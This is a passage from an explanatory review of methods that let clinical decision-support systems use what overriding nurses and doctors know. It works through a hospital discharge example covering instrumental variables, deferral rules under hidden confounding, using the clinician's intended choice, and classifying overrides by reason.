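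Any such experiment depends on one patient's treatment not affecting another's, which fails if an extra stay uses up the last bed. It also depends on the experiment not changing how people decide. A nurse who notices that the system ignores some overrides may stop checking its suggestions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes between randomising single decisions, individual decision-makers and groups of decision-makers, and examines whether studies measure how effects change as people gain experience with the algorithm. Randomising by ward would keep a nurse from seeing both versions, but would leave fewer independent units to compare.

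### Using chance that is already there

An instrumental variable is something that changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome. In the airline example from Shao, fuel costs can be the instrument. They raise or lower ticket prices but don't affect how many people want to fly, so the resulting changes in sales show the effect of price.

Transport breakdowns could do the same for the hospital. On days when no patient can leave, the hospital can use their outcomes to estimate the risk of keeping everyone. It would need a record of the breakdowns, and whatever caused them must not affect patients in any other way. For example, a snowstorm that also kept half the staff at home would make the estimate unreliable.

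If chance determines which nurse each patient sees, the nurse can serve as the instrument, as the judge did in the bail study. Suppose Nurse A always finds out whether a patient has anyone at home, and Nurse B finds out for only half of the patients who have nobody.

| Share of the nurse's patients | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed another night | 20% | 10% |
| Went home and fared badly | 4% | 9% |
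| Fared badly in total | 8% | 11% |

In the two nurses' pooled logs, another night still looks harmful, with bad outcomes for 20% of patients who stayed and about 8% of those who went home. But comparing the nurses shows that another night helps. Nurse A keeps 10 more patients in every 100 than the other nurse and has 3 fewer bad outcomes, so each extra stay lowers the risk by 30 percentage points, which is the true effect for patients with nobody at home.

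We can also rule out discharging everyone without choosing a value for Γ. At least 9% of patients would fare badly under that rule, because 9% of all Nurse B's patients already go home and fare badly. In total, only 8% of Nurse A's patients fare badly.

Chen and colleagues set out three conditions for using reviewers in this way:

- The reviewers must make different decisions about similar cases.
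- The assignment must have nothing to do with the hidden facts or the outcomes, which fails if the ward gives its most worrying patients to its best nurse.
- The reviewer must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. This is automatic in their setting, where the decision merely reveals an outcome, but it fails if Nurse A also arranges home visits.

Calculating the exact average risk of discharging everyone also requires that the difference between the nurses' discharge rates be unrelated to the patients' risk. This condition isn't met here, because the nurses differ only over patients with nobody at home. The exact formula divides the difference in bad outcomes after discharge by the difference in discharge rates, which gives (9% − 4%) / (90% − 80%) = 50%. That is the right risk for patients with nobody at home, but the average for all patients is 14%. Chen and colleagues consider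 the condition too strong for many uses and also derive ranges that don't need it. In this example, one such range is 9% to 19%.

The 30-point estimate itself assumes that Nurse A would keep everyone Nurse B keeps. Rambachan and colleagues think this kind of consistency is particularly unlikely among randomly assigned decision-makers. One nurse may worry most about falls and another about confusion. The estimate is also noisy. Even with 1,000 patients per nurse, its standard error would be about 15 points, half the size of the effect.

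A hospital might therefore do better to spend its money finding out the hidden fact. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) analyses this choice under a fixed budget, and favours a larger sample when the hidden factor is expensive to measure well or has little bearing on the decision. Neither condition holds here, because asking whether anybody is at home costs little and the answer determines the right decision.

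## How else can a system use what the overrider knows?

A system can use what the overrider knows by leaving some cases to them, by asking what they would do before it decides, or by recording the fact behind the override. Once a fact is recorded, the model can use it directly. The other two approaches need the overrider for each new case, but they also work for knowledge that is hard to record in a data field.

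### Leaving cases to the nurse

A deferral rule uses the recorded inputs to decide which cases go to a human. It can't pick out the patients with nobody at home, because it lacks the same fact as the model. It can only find kinds of record for which the nurse tends to do better, and hand over every patient with such a record. For a given record, Gao and Yin show that the system should defer when

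(average harm under the human's decisions) + (cost of the human's time) < (average harm under the model's rule).

A hidden confounder makes only the right-hand side hard to estimate. The log records how patients fared after the human's own decisions, so the left-hand side is a simple average.

Gao and Yin give a small example, restated here in terms of benefit. A hidden fact divides patients with identical records into two equal groups. Treatment gives the first group a benefit of 2, and no treatment gives the second group a benefit of 1. The wrong choice gives either group nothing. The human chooses correctly 80% of the time, for an average benefit of 1.2. Treating everyone would average only 1. But most of the treated patients in the log come from the group that benefits, so their average benefit is 1.6, and a naive learner would replace the human with a rule that treats everyone.

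Gao and Yin avoid this with the sensitivity limit Γ from the previous section. When Γ is 4, the benefit of treating everyone could be as low as 1, below the human's 1.2, so the system defers. Their method trains the treatment and deferral rules together to do as well as possible in the worst case that Γ allows. They proved that if Γ is large enough and the combined system still beats the human in that worst case, it really is better, apart from sampling error.

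A variant of the method gives each decision-maker a separate Γ and chooses whom to ask. On real credit records with simulated loan officers, one of whom was more likely to seek outside information, this variant did best when the values of Γ were correct.

### Three deferral rules for the same patients

Later methods build on the same sensitivity limit but decide differently when to defer. *When to Act and When to Ask* (Ghoummaid and Shalit, 2024) estimates a range for the average outcome of each action, and then gives each option a cost. For bad outcomes, the costs are:

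- **Taking an action:** its highest possible risk minus the other action's lowest possible risk. This is the most the system could regret the choice.
- **Deferring:** what happened after the human's decision (1 for a bad outcome, 0 for a good one) minus the highest possible risk of the action the human didn't take.

A classifier then learns to choose the option with the lowest penalty for each kind of record. The penalty for deferring is set in the human's favor, by assuming that the other action would have gone as badly as the range allows. Ghoummaid and Shalit also offer a version that assumes the other action would have gone as well as possible, which leads to fewer deferrals.

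In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that this deferral cost depends on a single recorded outcome, which is partly luck. In their example, higher scores are better, the ranges for two actions are 5 to 15 and 8 to 18, and the expert took the second action. If the recorded outcome is 17, deferring costs −12, and if it is 9, deferring costs −4. The objection is fair, but the two actions cost 13 and 7, so deferring has the lowest cost in both cases. Luck changes only how strongly the example pushes the classifier towards deferral.

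Their own method ignores the individual outcome and sets the deferral score to the overlap of the two ranges divided by their combined length, which in the example is 7/13, or about 0.54. The scores of the two actions add up to 1 and are 0.39 and 0.61 here. The system chooses the option with the highest score, so it takes the second action rather than deferring. Since one of the actions always scores at least 0.5, the system can defer only when the overlap is more than half of the combined length.

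The discharge case shows how much these choices can matter. In the previous section's version, 8% of patients fare badly under the nurse's decisions, and 14% would if everyone went home. We ignore the cost of the nurse's time and use the ranges already worked out for each Γ. With Γ at 10, the risk of faring badly is 4.1–14% if everyone is discharged and 5.6–78% if everyone is kept.

| Method | Γ = 2 (too low) | Γ = 10 (high enough) |
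|---|---|---|
| Gao and Yin, compared with the nurse | Discharge everyone | Defer |
| Ghoummaid and Shalit, benefit of the doubt | Defer | Defer |
| Li and colleagues | Discharge everyone | Discharge everyone |

With Γ at 10, Gao and Yin's method defers because discharging everyone could be worse than the nurse's 8%. In Ghoummaid and Shalit's method, discharging has a loss of 14 − 5.6 = 8.4 points. Deferring has a loss of 5 − 78 = −73 for the patients the nurse sent home and 20 − 14 = 6 for those who stayed, an average of about −57. In Li and colleagues' method, the overlap between the ranges for discharging and keeping patients is 11% of their combined length. The log has few patients who stayed, so the range for keeping is very wide and the overlap is small by comparison. This method would discharge everyone at any value of Γ in this example.

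The overlap also doesn't depend directly on how well the human does. Li and colleagues proved that better training brings a policy closer to the best one *as defined by their own scores*, which doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Ghoummaid and Shalit's guarantee is more relevant, but its condition is hard to meet. The result is at least as good as the expert's if the estimated ranges contain the patient's actual outcome under each action. A range such as 4.1–14% doesn't meet this condition, because an individual patient either fares badly (100%) or doesn't (0%).

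A system's decision to defer is also weak evidence that the human knows anything. If the nurse kept a random fifth of these patients, both methods that defer at Γ = 10 would still defer, even though 12.8% of patients would fare badly, compared with 8% if everyone were kept. When the ranges are this wide, deferral mostly means the log can't justify replacing the nurse.

### How well the deferral methods have done

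The published results disagree about which method is most robust. All three teams simulated data in the same way, with a true Γ of about 12. Ghoummaid and Shalit found that their method beat the human at every assumed Γ from about 1 to 55, while Gao and Yin's beat the human only when the assumed Γ was near the true value. Li and colleagues found that Ghoummaid and Shalit's method got much worse when the assumed Γ was wrong, while their own stayed stable. Each later team found its own method the most robust, so we don't put much weight on the ranking.

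Ghoummaid and Shalit ran a more informative test on records of premature infants with simulated outcomes. Their artificial expert always made the best choice if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59% of cases, and otherwise acted as in the original data. The combined system did best when it deferred to the expert in about 60% of cases, so it had apparently learned where the expert was strong. But the recorded inputs included whether the mother had worked, while a hospital log may have no field that marks where a nurse's judgement is good.

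On the same kind of data, Li and colleagues report that their method achieved a higher average outcome than Ghoummaid and Shalit's, with less than a third as many deferrals. That would save staff time if it held for actual overriders. Gao and Yin used labels from five real people, who judged whether sentences were scientific, but created the confounding themselves by removing examples.

All of these methods assume that people will decide deferred cases the same way they decided the logged ones. A nurse who receives only the hard cases might take more care or be too rushed to ask who is at home. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge this problem and add that their method can't directly accommodate an expert other than the one in the log.

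### Asking for the nurse's choice first

A system can ask what the person would do and use the answer as another input, instead of handing over the decision. The answer can carry information about the hidden fact even if the person uses that fact badly.

*Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) constructs an extreme case in which a physician deciding whether to give a drug considers the patient's mood and finances, which the model never receives. The table shows the chance of a good result for patients with a low steroid level, averaged over mood and finances.

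| Physician's intended choice | Good result without the drug | Good result with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 25% | 85% |
| Drug | 85% | 25% |
| All patients together | 55% | 55% |

A model without the physician's answer can use only the bottom row, so it can't do better than 55%. The physician gets 25%. A rule that does the opposite of what the physician intends gets 85%, because the physician's choice separates the patients perfectly even though the physician draws the wrong conclusion every time. In a simulation over many visits, the average reward was 79 for the rule that used the physician's choice, 50 for the best rule without it and 19 for the physician.

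Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, give the general rule. Let L be the recorded inputs, a′ the action the clinician intends, and Yᵃ the outcome if the patient receives action a, with higher values better. The system should choose

g(a′, L) = the action a with the highest E(Yᵃ | intended action = a′, L).

If the system knows these averages, the rule can't do worse than the best rule based on L alone, because it could always ignore the answer. It also can't do worse than the clinician, because it could always follow the answer.

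With two possible actions, the rule reduces to ignoring the clinician's answer, following it, or doing the opposite, depending on the kind of record. An ideal deferral rule already covers the first two, so asking adds something only where the opposite is best, which should be rare among competent staff. With more actions, asking can add more. For instance, a system could learn that when a particular nurse says "two more nights", one night is usually enough.

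Stensrud and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician. Doctors admitted women to elite maternity wards when they expected complications, and Semmelweis noticed that these women were dying of fever more often. Based on the death rates alone, the best rule was to send them elsewhere. But the women were dying because doctors came from autopsies without washing their hands, so finding out why admitting them did harm was far more useful than reversing the decision.

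### Where the numbers come from

An ordinary log lacks half of the averages this rule needs. In the discharge case, it shows a 20% risk for patients the nurse kept and 5% for those the nurse sent home, but not what each group's risk would have been under the other action.

Stensrud and colleagues show how to work this out from the average outcome when everyone gets the same action, which an experiment could measure. Suppose that 14% of all patients would fare badly if everyone went home. The 80% whom the nurse would discharge have a 5% risk, so they account for 0.8 × 5% = 4 percentage points. The other 10 points must come from the 20% whom the nurse would keep, so their risk at home is 10%/0.2 = 50%. This gives the true risk for patients with nobody at home, even though the data don't record which patients they are.

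Choosing an action takes even less information. The system should follow a nurse's intention to keep a patient if discharging everyone would lead to worse outcomes than the nurse's own decisions do. Of Nurse A's patients, 8% fare badly, and the comparison of two nurses in the previous section showed that at least 9% would if everyone went home. The hospital can therefore follow Nurse A's decisions to keep patients without sending anyone home at random.

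Stensrud and colleagues tried the method on 13,011 patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. They used age, sex and a score for organ failure, and treated bed occupancy as the source of chance variation in who was admitted.

| Rule for prompt admission | Estimated seven-day survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors did | 86% | 85–86% |
| Best rule based on the recorded inputs | 93% | 40–100% |
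| Rule that also uses the doctor's choice | 97% | 77–100% |

The intervals are too wide to show that either rule would save lives. The true best rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the doctors, but a rule estimated from limited data can do worse. Stensrud and colleagues give the same warning.

Bed occupancy can also make the doctor's answer more informative. Suppose a doctor admits everyone when beds are free, but only the most seriously ill when the unit is nearly full. A "yes" on a crowded day is then strong evidence that the patient is severely ill, even though occupancy by itself isn't evidence of how ill a patient is.

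### When the answers change

The rule depends on people continuing to choose as they did in the original data. If the physician in Zhang and Bareinboim's example learned that the system does the opposite of every answer, the physician might start giving false answers to get their way. The system would then do what the physician wanted, and the share of good results would fall from 85% to 25%, well below the 55% the system could achieve without asking the physician.

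An honest improvement by the physician would do the same damage. If the physician studied the results and began choosing correctly, the system would reverse those choices and again get 25%. Following the nurse is safer because a nurse has no reason to mislead a system that does what they suggest. But a nurse might try less hard if they think the system makes the final decision. If the nurse stopped asking who is at home and answered "discharge" for everyone, a system that followed the nurse would raise the risk from 8% to 14%.

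Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking clinicians what they would have chosen before they saw the study's results. Clinicians may find that hard to answer honestly, or at all. The system could instead display its advice for each possible choice, so that the doctor needn't reveal one. A doctor who intends to discharge a patient would see whether the advice for that intention agrees. But the guarantee no longer holds if the doctor then does something else. A hospital could limit the damage by regularly comparing the answers with those in the original data.

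### How often to ask

People's time is limited, so Zhang and Bareinboim also cap the share of the time that their system can consult the physician. The system decides when to consult within that limit.

| Share of the time the system may ask | Total reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Never | 12.2 |
| 10% | 13.0 |
| 50% | 15.6 |
| 90% | 18.7 |
| Always | 19.7 |

The reward rises almost in proportion to the budget because the physician's answer is about equally useful for every patient in this example. In a hospital where the nurse's knowledge matters for only a few kinds of patient, a small budget could provide most of the benefit.

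Zhang and Bareinboim proved that a system can ignore the human's advice without doing worse if the human's decisions depend only on inputs the system also has. They call the advice indispensable otherwise, which is too strong because the advice may reflect a hidden fact that would never change the best action. In that case, its boundary regret, described earlier, is zero.

The budget experiment assumes that the physician's behavior is already known. Learning it by trial and error can be slow, but a log helps because it already shows what happens when the system goes along with the person. In Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation, 5,000 logged decisions cut the learning time from 25 episodes to 2. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) studies the reverse case, in which a machine learns how to advise a human who makes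 the final decision. It proves that private information can make learning much harder in the worst case. The losses during learning can grow with the square root of the number of advice rules the machine considers. Without private information, and if each side has access to the other's possible rules, the losses need grow only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

### Sorting overrides by reason

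Developers can also try to find out why each override happened and use the reason to decide what to change. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes five types of clinician override. The table applies them to the discharge system.

| Type | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Private context | The patient said that nobody is at home | The inputs: add the missing fact |
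| Judgement | The nurse saw the same oxygen readings and thought them too low | The model's estimate of which action is better |
| Workflow | Transport has stopped for the day | Nothing: leave the case out of preference training |
| Protocol | The ward requires a consultant's signature | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | The nurse has never arranged oxygen at home | The estimate of the nurse's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

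Ordinary preference training assumes that every correction is a judgement override. Imitation would treat all five rows as evidence for keeping similar patients. Sorting the overrides this way is useful even without the rest of the framework, because it stops developers from changing the model's preferences when the problem is a missing input.

Singh and colleagues' main example is about the overrider's capability. Suppose a system correctly advises family doctors to start certain heart-failure patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes hospital admission less likely. Of 50 doctors, 35 override the advice because they don't trust themselves to start the drug safely, and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A model trained to follow the majority will learn to treat the advice as poor and stop giving it, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. The numbers are hypothetical,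 but the same bias could plausibly arise wherever good advice is hard to carry out.

### Weighting doctors by skill

Their remedy gives more weight to clinicians who are better at the task in question. Let r be the system's recommendation and a′ the clinician's alternative. R is the estimated value of an action for patient state s and organisational context c, which includes how the clinic is paid. The probability that a clinician prefers the alternative is

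P(a′ preferred to r) = σ( β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)] ), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

Here κ is the clinician's capability in that area, from 0 to 1, and σ again maps a number into that range. A higher κ means the clinician's choices follow the true values more closely, so those choices count for more in training.

The weights determine whether this preserves the sound advice. Singh and colleagues use a capability of about 0.2 for the less skilled doctors. Suppose the 15 who accept the advice have the maximum capability of 1, and β₀ is also 1.

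| β₁ | Weight of 35 overrides | Weight of 15 acceptances | What the model learns to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 15 | Referral |
| 1 | 42 | 30 | Referral |
| 4 | 63 | 75 | Starting the drug |

The correction works only if β₁ is more than 2.5 times β₀, even with perfect estimates of who is skilled. Singh and colleagues describe the framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but that robustness also depends on suitable values for these weights.

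Estimating skill is harder still. The system starts from credentials and experience, then rates clinicians by how well its current model predicts their choices. If the model has already learned to prefer referral, the 35 doctors who refer will look more skilled than the 15 who follow the good advice. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is circular, and propose checking the trained model against patient outcomes. But the adjustments they suggest for that check rely on recorded variables, so they wouldn't remove the false impression, described in the previous section, that another night in hospital harms patients.

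The rating could do harm when the overrider has private information. If one nurse finds out who is at home before deciding whether to discharge a patient, and another discharges everyone, a model can't predict the first nurse's decisions as well. Unless the system first recognises that the first nurse's overrides reflect private context, it will rate the better-informed nurse as less capable and give those decisions less weight.

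Singh and colleagues report no test of the framework and write that validation is "underway". They work at Altitude, and the framework grew out of a live deployment, so they have a commercial interest in the idea that override data are valuable. They acknowledge other weaknesses, such as the risk that giving experienced clinicians extra weight could reinforce a bad habit those clinicians share. They also suggest occasionally showing low-ranked advice, so that clinicians can still correct a model that has wrongly stopped giving it.

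### Finding out the reason

Most logs don't state which type an override belongs to, so the system has to infer it. Singh and colleagues suggest several clues:

- A small change to a dose suggests private context or judgement, while a completely different course of action suggests protocol or capability.
- A clinician who overrides the same kind of advice for every patient may lack a skill, whereas overrides in scattered cases suggest something about those patients.
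- If most skilled colleagues accept the advice, capability becomes more likely.

These clues can't establish the type of an individual override, so Singh and colleagues have the system give each override a probability of belonging to each type. They haven't shown that training reaches a stable answer when the types, the skills and the values of actions all depend on one another.

A typed or selected reason is more direct evidence, though Singh and colleagues call it a noisy label and don't measure how often clinicians' stated reasons are accurate. A hospital could check this by having a second person ask the patients in a random sample of overrides marked "nobody at home". It should also check some overrides with other reasons, since busy staff may choose whichever menu item is quickest.

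Asking for reasons also takes clinicians' time. Singh and colleagues argue that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation would be intolerable, and recommend one or two clicks. They don't measure this burden either. By their rough estimate, a clinician with 200 patients receives 400 to 600 recommendations a week, so ten seconds on each would take between 67 and 100 minutes. Asking only about overrides would take less time, but perhaps not much less, since a systematic review they cite found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. They see such overrides as a rich source of preferences, but they also cite work that links alert fatigue to workload and repeated alerts. At the upper end of that range, many overrides may be reflexive, and asking for a reason would then produce many meaningless answers.

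A hospital can avoid much of this burden by turning a common reason for overrides into a question that staff answer before the system makes its suggestion. The hospital then has an answer for patients who go home as well as for those who stay. Staff need to answer it only for patients whose discharge might depend on it, so the system could skip the question for someone with a high fever.
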